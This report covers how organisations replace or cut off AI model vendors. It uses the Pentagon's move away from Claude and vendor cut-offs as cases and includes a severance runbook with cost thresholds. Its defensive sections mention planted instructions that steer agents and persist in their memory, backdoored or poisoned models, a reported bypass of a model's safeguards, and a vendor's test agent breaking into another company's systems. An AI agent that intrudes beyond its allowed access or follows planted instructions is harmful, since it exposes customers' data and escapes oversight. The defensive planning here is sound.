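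Palantir had to rebuild parts of its Maven Smart System as well as change the model, because the system contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. The military uses Maven for intelligence analysis and targeting. Military Times reports that some Pentagon staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel, and that developers stood to lose agents they had built. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff deliberately delayed the switch, and one federal agency's technology chief planned to do so in the hope of a settlement.

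Progress was uneven. By 20 March, a Marine Corps officer had said that his service would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in June. On 10 September, 195 days after Trump's order, Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved, that Maven had moved "months ago", and that the remaining work would move by the end of September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

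Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, quotes Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, as saying on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude without any operational impact. But the Pentagon itself confirmed this only later that month, about eight months after the order, in a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk Designation*. BBC sources said that the Pentagon was still using Claude the week before, for research, analysis and intelligence, and that Claude was part of Maven, according to TVN24's Polish-language report *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"* ("The Pentagon's problems with AI: 'You can't just plug it in and run it'").

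These accounts may be compatible. Palantir could have made other models available in Maven while some users kept older workflows that still called Claude. In that case, Palantir would have replaced Claude without cutting it off completely. Michael's later comments leave some doubt even about the October statement. In an interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), when asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he ruled out only war activities, supply-chain activities and the uses Anthropic refuses.

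If Michael's 90% is right, most of the work moved well within Saunders' 12 to 18 months, possibly in part because the Pentagon kept Maven and changed the model inside it, whereas Saunders was describing a whole new system. But Michael didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or requests, and the rest took several more weeks. He and Sankar also had reason to make the change sound easy, while staff who preferred Claude had reason to exaggerate the difficulty. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown analyst and former Pentagon official, told the BBC that the delay showed how hard it is to remove these tools once an organisation has integrated them.

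Eight months would be disastrous for a customer with a compromised model. The Pentagon could tolerate the delay because the dispute was about terms of use. If an attacker had been steering Claude, every request during that time would have added to the damage. But staff would probably not delay removing a model that was leaking secrets, so they might remove it faster and lose more work as a result.

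### What the appeal court treated as a risk

On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's model after deployment. The court still found a risk because Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. The court also cited tasks the model had supposedly refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

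Any vendor that trains and updates its own model has the same kind of influence over that model. Changing vendors therefore won't remove the influence, though a customer may trust the new vendor more or negotiate better control over updates.

The matter is not yet settled. A California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August over a separate designation, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). A contractor that has removed Claude therefore has some reason to keep its old prompts and test results in case it is allowed to use Claude again.

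### How much notice customers got

In June 2026, customers of two other Anthropic models lost access without notice. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. It understood the government's concern to be a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, but said the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

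am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) ("The US orders Anthropic to keep foreigners away from its best AI models") describes what customers experienced. In Anthropic's own products, new sessions switched to the customer's default model or to the older Opus 4.8. Open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, and so did calls from customers' programs. Anthropic advised developers to move to its other models.

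This was a mild test, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few customers can have built much around it. Customers could also switch to another Anthropic model under the same API key and contract. Switching would not have helped if an intruder had reached Anthropic's systems, or if the order had covered everything Anthropic sells.

OpenAI gave Cursor much longer. SpaceX bought the company behind the code editor in August 2026, and on 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models. It proposed 12 November as the end date, which gave 76 days' notice, the most the contract allowed, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). OpenAI said it could not be sure that SpaceX would respect its terms. It also refused to supply new models in the meantime, according to Business Today's *OpenAI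 vs Elon Musk* (2026), so Cursor's OpenAI models would have started to become outdated before the cut-off.

Cursor already offered models from several vendors, and OpenAI's accounted for only about 5% of its users' traffic, which supports the view that models are interchangeable for Cursor as a business. Developers who relied on OpenAI's models would be more affected. They could enter their own OpenAI keys, but according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), these would not work with features including autocomplete, background agents and Cursor's command-line tool.

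OpenAI never cut off access. On 12 November, the day of the planned cut-off, it extended access without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* ("OpenAI makes a U-turn"). On 2 December it signed a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the product Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output. Customers could not have counted on this reversal, and any who waited for it would have had no time left to switch if OpenAI had refused.

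Ordinary retirements are more predictable. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5, o3 and several related models.

| Case | Notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon | Six months | The Pentagon announced the end of use about two months late |
| OpenAI's models in Cursor | 76 days | OpenAI extended access on the last day, then signed a new agreement |
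| GPT-5 and o3 | Six months | Shutdown set for 11 December 2026, after which calls fail |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None | Calls failed, and Anthropic's own products switched to another model |

### What has to change in a swap

Even a move between two models from the same vendor takes some work. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), most code needs only a new model name, but there are several exceptions. GPT-5 had a "minimal" setting for how much the model reasons before it answers, which the replacements lack. One replacement can call tools only through OpenAI's newer interface. The recommended successor to GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input and 2.5 times as much for output, so a customer with a fixed budget may need a different model.

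A gateway can translate requests between vendors' formats, but the new model may still respond differently to the same request. Over months, the retailer's developers will have adjusted their prompt to the old model's behavior. If that model promised refunds too readily, they may have repeated the refund limit three times. Given the same prompt, a more cautious model might refuse valid refunds. The new model may also choose a different tool, or call the right one before it has the customer's order number.

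Safety filters differ too. A strict filter might block a customer's request for help because she wrote that her kettle "exploded" and burned her hand, so the retailer should test harmless messages that sound alarming. It should also repeat its tests with planted instructions, because a model that answers customers better may be easier for an attacker to steer.

The retailer can reuse its test questions on a replacement model, provided that it owns them and has recorded the right answers. But many companies use one model to grade another's answers. If the retailer's grading model comes from the vendor it has just cut off, the retailer loses that model too.

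Customers who replace a vendor's model can't take their fine-tuned version with them, because they normally have no copy of its weights. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same day as the base model. Customers can reuse their training examples to fine-tune another model, then test the result from scratch.

Approvals may take longest. The retailer's lawyers have to review the new vendor's contract and how the vendor handles customer data, and a bank or defence contractor may also need a regulator or customer to accept the change. Suppose the retailer needs ten working days for this review, four to adapt its prompts and tools, five for testing and one to rebuild its document search. If it does these in sequence, the swap takes 20 working days, although changing the model's name in its software takes only a minute. The retailer could do nearly all of this work in advance, leaving perhaps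 one day's work for the emergency.

### Why stored embeddings do not transfer

An embedding model converts a piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To let its agent search 100,000 help articles, the retailer computes and stores an embedding for each one. When a customer asks a question, the same model computes an embedding for the question, and the search returns the articles whose embeddings are closest to it.

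An embedding's numbers have meaning only within the model that produced them. Suppose model A places an article about refunds at (1, 0) and one about kettles at (0, 1), while model B places refunds at (0, 1) and kettles at (1, 0). Either model works well alone. But if the retailer keeps A's stored numbers and converts new questions with B, then B places a question about refunds at (0, 1), and the search returns the article about kettles without reporting an error. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and if the two models produce lists of different lengths, the search fails outright, which is easier to notice.

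The retailer must therefore recompute every stored embedding when it changes the embedding model. It can't delay this by using the new model only for new articles, because questions would no longer match the old ones. If the old model is cut off suddenly, search stops working immediately because nothing can convert new questions into that model's embeddings.

Recomputing the embeddings may be cheap. If each article has 1,000 tokens (the units of text by which vendors charge), the collection has 100 million. At an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens, recomputing its embeddings would cost $10, and at a million tokens a minute it would take 100 minutes. A law firm with 10 million documents of 5,000 tokens would pay $5,000 and wait about 35 days at the same speed. Both firms would need the original text, because they can't reliably recover a document from its embedding. They would also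 have to check that the new search finds the right documents.

The embedding model does not have to come from the same vendor as the model that writes the answers. The retailer could run an open-weight embedding model on its own machines. Losing its main vendor would then not affect the stored embeddings.

### What a second vendor is worth

Michael said that relying on one model would have been a mistake even if the Pentagon hadn't fallen out with Anthropic, because the model could have fallen behind its rivals. By October, Pentagon users could choose among models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. The Pentagon can easily afford several models, but whether a smaller customer should pay for them depends on how much a stoppage would cost it.

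The yearly value of a prepared second vendor is roughly

*V* = (1 − *s*) × (*p* × *d* + *o*) × *L*

where *p* is the chance of suddenly losing the first vendor in a year, *d* is the number of working days that preparation saves, *o* is the number of days lost to ordinary outages, *L* is the cost of a lost day, and *s* is the share of these losses that would hit the second vendor too.

If the retailer puts *p* at 5% and *d* at 19, preparation saves an average of 0.95 days a year. If the retailer can switch within minutes, it might save another two days during ordinary outages. At $2,000 a day, the second vendor is worth $5,900 a year if no failure affects both vendors. Keeping the prompts and tests up to date might take an engineer eight days a year at $600 a day, or $4,800. The second vendor pays for itself, mostly because of the ordinary outages. But if 30% of failures affect both vendors,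 its value falls to $4,130 and the retailer loses money. A company that loses $20,000 a day would gain in either case.

Estimating *s* is difficult. Two vendors may rent machines in the same cloud region, or the customer may reach both through one gateway. Clubic relays a report that Anthropic pays SpaceX, which also owns xAI, $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity. A customer with Claude as its main model and Grok as its backup may therefore depend on one company's data centres for both. If two vendors train on the same poisoned web pages, both models could acquire the same backdoor. A planted tool description could also steer both models, and a government order could cover both companies. The UK's minister for AI said that the suspension of Fable 5 raised the question of technological sovereignty. Adding a second American vendor would do little to resolve that question.

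Adding a second vendor also gives another company access to customer data. The retailer can limit this by keeping the second vendor's key disabled and testing with made-up customer records, but then it can't switch within minutes, so the second vendor would help less during short outages.

Some fallbacks cost less than a contract with a second vendor. Once a customer has downloaded an open-weight model, no vendor can withdraw the file, though somebody must maintain the machine and the answers may be worse. People can also handle urgent refunds, as some Pentagon staff did their searches in Excel. For an accountancy practice with twelve staff, a list of who will book meetings and write invoices by hand is probably better value than a second contract, and it would still work if both vendors failed.

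*OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that prompts, project rules, tests and agents' stored memory should not depend on one provider reached through one platform. A customer that keeps them in its own repository can take them to a new vendor, even if some need rewriting.

### Drills that would test both views

A drill could test the claim that models are interchangeable. The retailer would run its 435 test questions on the second vendor's model, changing only the name and format. If the score stayed within five points of the old one, the claim would hold for that job. If it fell by 20 points, the developers would adapt the prompts, run the test again and record how many hours this took. They should check tool calls and wrongly refused requests separately, because a model can score well on average and still send refunds to the wrong card.

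The next drill should be a real cut-off, at a time the staff don't expect. An engineer disables the first vendor's key and blocks its addresses for a working day. The retailer records how long it takes to complete one real task, how long until the usual volume of work resumes, and how much people had to do by hand. Blocking the addresses should reveal forgotten programs that call the vendor with another key. It won't reveal where the vendor is also a fourth party (a supplier's own supplier). If the retailer's helpdesk software calls the same model from its maker's machines, the retailer has to ask the maker to find out.

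Drills at a single company would reveal little about how quickly other companies could replace a model. If 50 companies published their replacement times, researchers could compare companies that have fine-tuned models, large document stores or strict approval rules with companies that have none of these. If nearly all recovered within a day, a tested model name and API key for a second model would be enough preparation for most customers. If the engineering took two days and the approvals two months, customers would do better to get a second vendor approved early than to spend more on portable software.

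The vendor's usage records would also show whether the old model had been fully removed, since any request after the cut-off means something is still connected to it. If the Pentagon published the date of Maven's last request to Claude, that would settle whether Palantir removed the model months before September or only in October.

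## What a severance runbook should contain

Finding a program that still calls a disconnected vendor is one of the last jobs in a severance, and a team that has worked all night can easily forget it. A runbook lists that job and the ones before it, with a name beside each. Suppose an insurer runs 40 agents that answer policyholders and arrange repairs. They all use one vendor's model, and each starts its own local copy of the same email tool server. The insurer's runbook needs these parts:

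| Part | Failure it prevents | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency record | Staff miss a copy or a credential | Guidance and incidents |
| Triggers | An alert arrives and nobody acts | Incidents |
| Authority | The engineer on call waits for a manager | Guidance on roles, judgement on limits |
| Levels of disconnection | Staff must choose between everything and nothing | Guidance |
| Fallbacks | Staff reconnect a bad component because the work can't wait | Guidance and incidents |
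| Contacts and contract rights | The vendor doesn't answer, or refuses to help | Mostly judgement |
| Order of actions | An early step destroys evidence or leaves a way back in | Guidance and incidents |
| Reconnection conditions | The attacker returns with the component | Guidance and incidents |
| Drills | The plan works only on paper | Guidance on frequency, judgement on pass marks |

"Guidance" means advice from a public agency, an industry body or security practitioners. "Judgement" means the item follows from reasoning and nobody appears to have tested it. All the insurer's time limits and dollar figures are judgement.

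### The dependency record

The record for the email server might look like this:

| Field | The insurer's entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and deputy | Head of claims systems, senior developer | Nobody can answer questions at night |
| Version and source | One release, from the internal registry | Staff can't tell whether a warning applies |
| Locations | 40 agents on 12 machines | Copies survive the clean-up |
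| Credentials | 40 send-only tokens, all issued to one application at the mail service | A thief keeps access after staff delete the server |
| Data | Names, addresses and claim details in outgoing mail | The insurer doesn't know whom to notify |
| Fourth parties | The mail service's cloud host | A supplier's supplier fails and nobody makes the connection |
| Systems affected | Repair bookings and claims letters | Staff are afraid to cut, or stop something they didn't expect |

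The version entry should list the packages inside the server. In August 2026 a worm spread through npm from keyv, a small library for storing temporary data. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages* puts the affected packages' combined downloads at 2 billion a month. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, points out that very few victims had installed keyv themselves. It was usually installed as a dependency three levels below a common code-checking tool, so a record of directly installed packages would have missed it.

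The last row helps an engineer resist pressure not to block a key. Elastic, a security company, found that the attackers behind the worm published stolen GitHub tokens beside a message claiming that blocking the key would crash other companies' live servers. An engineer who can look up what depends on the key can check that claim.

Fourth parties, the suppliers of an insurer's suppliers, are harder to control. CISA's order on Ivanti products also applied to cloud providers that held federal information, but an insurer can't give orders to fourth parties. It can ask each supplier to name its own suppliers and pass on their security notices. The insurer should also keep a copy of the record offline, where neither an agent nor an intruder can edit it.

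### Triggers and the authority to cut

In the July 2026 attack that prompted SANS's readiness questions, the victim's detection tools worked, but the alerts arrived over a weekend with the wrong severity and didn't page anyone. Each trigger in the runbook should therefore page a named person and specify a first response:

- If the maker or a malware database reports that the installed version is malicious, sever it.
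- If the component contacts an unlisted address, isolate it. If an agent makes a tool call its task doesn't need, restrict the agent and look for the cause.
- If somebody uses a decoy credential, isolate the system that held it. SANS recommends planting decoys because an automated attacker tries everything it finds.
- If a credible report lacks confirmation, estimate the probability and apply the decision rule below.
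- If the vendor, a court or a government ends the service, start the fallback. ITPro reports that an AI Emergency Button Act followed the AI Kill Switch Act into the US Congress in September 2026, so customers may face more such triggers.

Someone must be able to act on an alert at 3 a.m. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) lists at least four natural owners of an AI incident: the security team, the AI platform team, the application's owner, and the privacy or legal office. If all four must agree, the on-call engineer will spend the first hour calling them, so the runbook should settle in advance who decides, as the Coalition for Secure AI's framework does.

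The insurer could let the engineer on call order any cut that staff can reverse within four hours, and a full severance if the maker has confirmed the compromise or a malware database lists it. Only the incident commander should be able to order a reconnection, because a mistaken one may let the attacker back in, which is worse than losing some hours of work to a mistaken cut. The engineer also needs a written promise that nobody will punish an honest false alarm. If a caller asks for a cut, the engineer should call back on a known number, since an attacker could use a false warning to cause an outage.

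### Four levels of disconnection

| Level | What staff do | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Restrict to read-only | Hold every action that sends, pays, deletes or changes something | Whatever the component can still read |
| 2. Isolate | Block traffic in both directions and stop the agents that use the component | Services that accept a stolen credential |
| 3. Sever | Revoke credentials and remove code, settings, caches and agent memory | Data already stolen and any hidden way back in |
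| 4. Ban | Block the component's name, versions and addresses in the registry, gateway and firewall | A copy under another name |

Level 1 suits a suspect model, because an application can hold the model's requests until a person approves them. It does little against hostile code running on the insurer's machines, because that code can bypass the application and open its own connections. If a local server is suspect, staff should start at level 2.

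Staff must be able to use the lower levels without releasing new software. Meghnagi and colleagues want the team to be able to revoke an agent's access to one connector in minutes, without redeploying the application. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in four other countries support reversible measures more generally, asking organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency (quoted in TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises*).

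### Fallbacks, contacts and contract rights

For each job the component does, the runbook should name a fallback, the person who starts it, and the date of its last test. In IT Brew's *What can IT pros do if an AI vendor disappears?*, Estela Lauricella-Thota of the consultancy Cognizant advises ranking workflows by how critical they are and testing a continuity plan for the important ones. The insurer might decide that roadside assistance must resume within an hour and that claims letters can wait until Monday.

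A fallback is also necessary because a component can become unavailable without an attack. The Los Angeles school district launched a chatbot called Ed in March 2024. By July, the company that made it had furloughed most of its staff, and the chatbot was off. A district with its own copy of the content and a list of staff to answer questions could have kept helping families.

The contact list should include the vendor's security team, because a support ticket may go unread until morning. It should also include the mail service, the insurer's lawyer and an outside investigator. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), joint advice from agencies in five countries, recommends that responders communicate outside the affected network. The insurer therefore needs those phone numbers on paper, or in an account that doesn't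 use its normal login.

An organization's contract determines what it can demand once it reaches the vendor. The organization would want the right to suspend the service without penalty, notice of suspected intrusions within a day, preservation of the vendor's logs, and a written account of the cause before it reconnects. Small customers may not get all of these terms, and the runbook should record any the vendor refused so that nobody relies on them during an incident.

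### The order of actions

| Step | Why it comes here | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve logs | Later steps may overwrite them | Guidance |
| 2. Stop outgoing traffic and running agents | This ends most of the theft quickly and keeps agents from acting on planted text | Guidance and incidents |
| 3. Revoke credentials at the issuer | A stolen copy works elsewhere until the issuer refuses it | Incidents |
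| 4. Remove code, settings, caches and agent memory | Any of them can restore the connection or the attacker's instructions | Incidents |
| 5. Search for misuse | The search shows what else the thief saw or changed | Guidance |
| 6. Rotate what was exposed | A new secret is safe only when the thief can't read it | Incidents |
| 7. Start the fallback | Work resumes on systems the attacker doesn't control | Judgement |
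| 8. Verify that nothing still connects | Staff often miss a copy or a credential | Incidents |

Preserving logs should take only minutes, because the company must have collected them before the incident. Meghnagi and colleagues list the minimum to log as prompts, outputs, tool calls, searches of stored documents, and the identity behind each request. The Coalition for Secure AI adds that investigators need the raw output, since a model may answer a repeated prompt differently. The engineer stops automatic deletion and copies recent logs to a place the component can't reach. If that takes more than ten minutes while data is leaving, she should move to step 2 and finish later.

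The responder should leave the machines running while blocking their traffic, so that the data in memory survives as evidence. For compromised Ivanti devices, CISA also required copies of the hard drives, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA issues emergency directive to FCEB agencies on Ivanti Connect Secure*.

*NSA MCP security report*, a summary of the US National Security Agency's guidance, says that MCP does not require a process for expiring or revoking tokens. So the engineer must cancel each token at the service that issued it, then confirm that the service refuses it.

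Removing a compromised component takes longer than deleting a package. StepSecurity, a security company, found that a May 2026 worm installed itself in the settings of coding assistants and editors, and in operating-system services that survive a restart. In the keyv attack, some malicious code ran when a person or a coding agent merely opened a copied project folder. Marinho notes that this endangered security engineers who copied the project to investigate it, so they should open suspect files only on an isolated machine. Deepwatch advises purging the poisoned versions from internal registries, which could otherwise reinstall them. For agents with memory, the Coalition recommends that staff save a copy as evidence, then reset the memory and purge the conversation history.

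A machine that ran hostile code may still be unsafe after these steps. OSV's *MAL-2026-3469* (2026) warns that removing one such package may not remove everything it installed, and advises changing secrets from a different computer. Marinho would rebuild any machine that definitely ran the keyv code.

The runbook separates revocation from rotation so that staff don't issue new credentials while some old ones still work, as Trivy's maintainers did. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* reports that their rotation lasted a few days. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* concludes that a company should revoke every credential at once before issuing replacements. At step 6, staff also replace anything else the search shows was exposed. For example, if a thief could open a password vault, Deepwatch advises replacing the secrets inside it as well as the token that opened it.

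Trivy also shows why the last step matters. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) says the team contained the 19 March attack within about three hours, by 20:38 UTC, but it lists one component as dangerous until 05:40 the next morning. On 22 March the attackers published two more malicious images and made internal code public. A team should not report success until it has restarted its systems, tried the old credentials and watched the logs for new connections. The *Agentic AI addendum*, an Australian government policy from the Digital Transformation Agency, also warns that poor decommissioning can leave access in place.

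### When the order should change

The keyv worm made it dangerous to revoke a stolen GitHub token too early, because a hidden program tested the token every minute and ran the attacker's instructions as soon as GitHub rejected it. Marinho couldn't say what those instructions did, because the attacker could change them remotely. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* reports that a similar program in the May attack deleted the user's files.

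For this worm, Marinho recommends isolating the machine, preserving evidence, removing the malicious program, and only then revoking the token. Isolation is safe because a disconnected machine never receives GitHub's rejection. But the thief can use a stolen token elsewhere until someone revokes it. If the team is confident it has isolated every infected machine, revoking sooner seems reasonable, provided that no machine reconnects before staff have cleaned or rebuilt it. If the team may have missed some machines, it has to weigh the damage the thief could do with the token against the loss of files on those machines.

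The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists early password resets and address blocks as common mistakes, because the intruder may notice and switch to another account or address. When an intruder already has several ways into a network, the team may do better to find them all quietly and close them together. This advice suits a patient human intruder, but if a hostile package is copying out a password every minute, the insurer should stop its traffic at once.

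Some services can't stop without endangering people. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to send dangerous laboratory results to a doctor within minutes. If the hospital disconnects the model first, an urgent result could wait in a queue. The hospital should first assign two people to read incoming results, keep the agent running in read-only mode until they confirm they have started, and then disconnect the model. The handover needs its own time limit, perhaps 15 minutes, or staff may keep postponing the disconnection.

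### How sure to be before cutting

The Coalition for Secure AI asks organisations to define decision thresholds in advance. One simple threshold comes from comparing two expected losses. Let *p* be the probability that the component is compromised, *C* the cost of an hour's outage, and *H* the cost of an hour's use of a compromised component. Cutting costs *C* an hour, and continuing costs an average of *pH*. The insurer should therefore cut when

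*p* > *C* ÷ *H*

With *C* at $20,000 and *H* at $1 million, the threshold is 2%. Managers who wait until a compromise seems 50% likely are accepting an expected loss of $500,000 an hour to avoid a loss of $20,000 an hour.

A partial cut lowers *C*, which lowers the threshold. Suppose the insurer makes a person approve every payment and outgoing message. This costs $4,000 an hour in delays and prevents 90% of the harm, so it is worthwhile when *p* exceeds $4,000 ÷ $900,000, or about 0.44%. Moving from there to a full cut costs another $16,000 an hour and prevents the remaining $100,000 of harm, so it is worthwhile when *p* exceeds 16%.

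| Probability of compromise | Expected hourly cost of continuing | Partial cut | Full cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | **$2,000** | $4,200 | $20,000 |
| 5% | $50,000 | **$9,000** | $20,000 |
| 30% | $300,000 | $34,000 | **$20,000** |

In the same calculation, the threshold for a full cut is lower when service can be restored quickly. If the insurer needs four hours to check a suspicion and one more to restore service, a full cut causes five hours of outage to avoid four hours of possible harm, so the threshold rises from 2% to 2.5%. If restoring takes 20 hours, the threshold is 12%.

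The rule treats harm as evenly spread over time, but a thief may copy the whole customer database in the first ten minutes. Waiting an hour for better evidence would then lose almost all the benefit of cutting the component off. If the theft has already ended, as it had before Salesloft's first notice about Drift, an immediate cut prevents much less harm. Some harms, such as an injury after wrong medical advice, can't be undone. The runbook should set a fixed trigger for cutting the component off in those cases, whatever the outage costs.

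Nobody knows *H* exactly either, and using the most likely value can mislead. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a compromise costs $100,000 an hour and a 10% chance that it costs $9.1 million. The most likely cost gives a threshold of 20%, but the average cost, $1 million an hour, gives 2%. The insurer should use the average, or cut the component off even sooner if the worst outcome would bankrupt it.

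A 2% threshold means many false alarms. Of 50 suspicions that each have a 2% chance of being right, about 49 will be wrong. The rule includes the outages they cause, but not the risk that engineers begin to ignore alerts or that a rival sends false reports. Starting with a partial cut makes each false alarm less disruptive. The insurer should also record how many alarms were real, because otherwise its estimates of *p* will remain guesses.

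### A malicious update reaches 40 agents

The insurer's internal registry copies new releases automatically. At 23:40 on a Saturday, it distributes a malicious release of the email server to all 40 agents. Together the agents send 240 messages an hour, and the release copies each message to an attacker.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:10 | A malware database lists the release, and the insurer's scanner pages the engineer on call |
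| 02:15 | She confirms the version and orders a full severance |
| 02:18 | She stops log deletion and copies the day's logs |
| 02:24 | One firewall rule isolates all 12 machines, and the agents stop |
| 02:30 | She checks for reports of a revocation trap and finds none, but keeps the machines isolated |
| 02:34 | She suspends the application at the mail service, which disables all 40 tokens |
| 02:37 | She tries an old token, and the service refuses it |
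| 03:10 | A simple program on a clean machine sends urgent roadside notices with a new credential |
| 03:30 | A colleague copies two machines' memory, bans the release in the registry and begins rebuilding |
| 06:30 | A search finds three more copies on developers' laptops, which the record had omitted |
| 09:00 | The privacy officer receives a list of affected policyholders |

The attacker received about 656 messages between 23:40 and 02:24. Only 56 of them were sent after the engineer was paged, so a faster response could have stopped very few. Her authority to act without a manager stopped far more, because if she had waited for one until 08:00 on Monday, the attacker would have received about 7,100 more messages.

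Staff did not apply the C/H rule, because the listing made the compromise nearly certain. The three laptops could still have undone much of the work. Their tokens no longer worked, but a developer who saw an error on Monday might have issued new ones. Staff isolated the laptops and searched them for other secrets. They declared the server gone on Monday morning, after a restart test and a full day without a connection attempt.

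### An unconfirmed report about the model

At 14:00 on a Tuesday, a researcher with a good track record reports that an intruder altered the vendor's model. The vendor replies that it is investigating. The insurer has seen no unusual tool calls, but this is only slightly reassuring, because a backdoor may stay inactive until triggered.

The incident commander guesses that *p* is 5%. She doesn't need a precise figure, because a partial cut has the lowest expected loss for any *p* between 0.44% and 16%. At 14:20 she requires a person to approve every payment and outgoing message.

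At 14:25 an engineer runs the insurer's fixed test questions and saves the answers. The vendor may change or withdraw the model within hours, and the customer can't recover this evidence later. At 14:30 the commander calls the vendor's security team and asks what the intruder could reach and when, and which versions the vendor has examined.

Meanwhile, other staff test the second vendor's model. By 15:40 it can handle 80% of the usual work, which lowers the cost of a full cut from $20,000 an hour to $4,000. The partial cut also costs $4,000 an hour in delays but leaves $5,000 an hour in expected harm, so a full cut is now the better choice, even though nobody has learned anything new about the report. At 15:45 the commander switches models and disables the first vendor's key.

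On Thursday at 15:45, the vendor explains that the researcher mistook a fault in a third party's router for tampering. The false alarm has cost the insurer about $198,000, but at a 5% chance of compromise, the expected loss from doing nothing over the same period would have been nearly $2.5 million.

| Step | Email server | Vendor's model |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | Full severance, on confirmation | Partial cut, on the C/H rule |
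| Evidence | Logs and machine memory | Logs and the model's current answers |
| Outgoing traffic | Blocked at once | Held for approval, then blocked |
| Credentials | Revoked within half an hour | Vendor key disabled after the fallback works |
| Removal | Code, settings and caches on every machine | Settings that name the model, and notes it wrote to agents' memory |
| Fallback | Started after isolation | Started before the full cut |
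| Verification | No copy starts and no old token works | The vendor's usage records show no further requests |

The notes in memory were hard to deal with because the insurer didn't know on Tuesday which dates were suspect. If an intruder had altered the model in March, a note from April might contain planted instructions. The insurer could set aside every note the model had written and let the agents work without them until the vendor answered.

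### When the vendor's agent breaks in

A vendor can also be the intruder, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Suppose the insurer finds an unfamiliar program reading its claims files, and it later turns out to come from the test systems of the insurer's own model vendor. Staff should block the program as soon as they find it and work out who sent it afterwards. ASD (2026) warned in August that agents might find and exploit weaknesses at speed and scale, so the program could do more damage while staff wait for the vendor to return a call.

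Disabling the insurer's vendor key may not stop the program, because it could have entered through a flaw on a public website. The insurer decides separately, using the C/H rule, whether to keep using the vendor's model. A vendor that has lost control of a test may have other problems, which is a reason to raise *p*, but the loss of control doesn't show that anyone has tampered with the model.

The insurer should ask the vendor's security team to:

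- stop the test and every copy of the agent;
- preserve the full transcript, including the agent's tool calls;
- list the addresses, accounts and credentials it used, and the files it took;
- keep the insurer's data out of training, hold it for the investigation, and then delete it;
- name any other company to which the agent passed that data.

The transcript may be better evidence than anything the insurer has, because it could show failed attempts and how the agent chose its targets. But the vendor has an interest in making the break-in look small. The insurer should compare the transcript with its own logs and ask an outside investigator to examine any gaps. Its lawyer must also decide whom to notify, because the insurer may still have a duty to report lost personal data even though the intruder meant well.

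Staff should avoid using the vendor's model to analyse the break-in. Even a model from an unrelated vendor may refuse to examine hostile material, so Meghnagi and colleagues suggest arranging access to an alternative beforehand, such as an open-weight model in an isolated environment. Staff must then replace every credential the agent could have used. In the July attack, according to SANS, the victim rotated every credential and rebuilt about a third of its environment, so the runbook should allow days for this work.

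### Conditions for reconnecting

A component should return only when the incident commander has evidence for each of these points:

1. The maker has explained how the attacker got in and what now prevents a repeat.
2. Staff have compared the new release with the last sound one, or the vendor has said what it checked in a hosted model.
3. Staff have rebuilt the affected machines and issued new credentials with no more access than the job needs.
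4. The component passes its ordinary tests and a set of hostile ones.
5. The search for misuse has ended, and its findings don't point to another way in.

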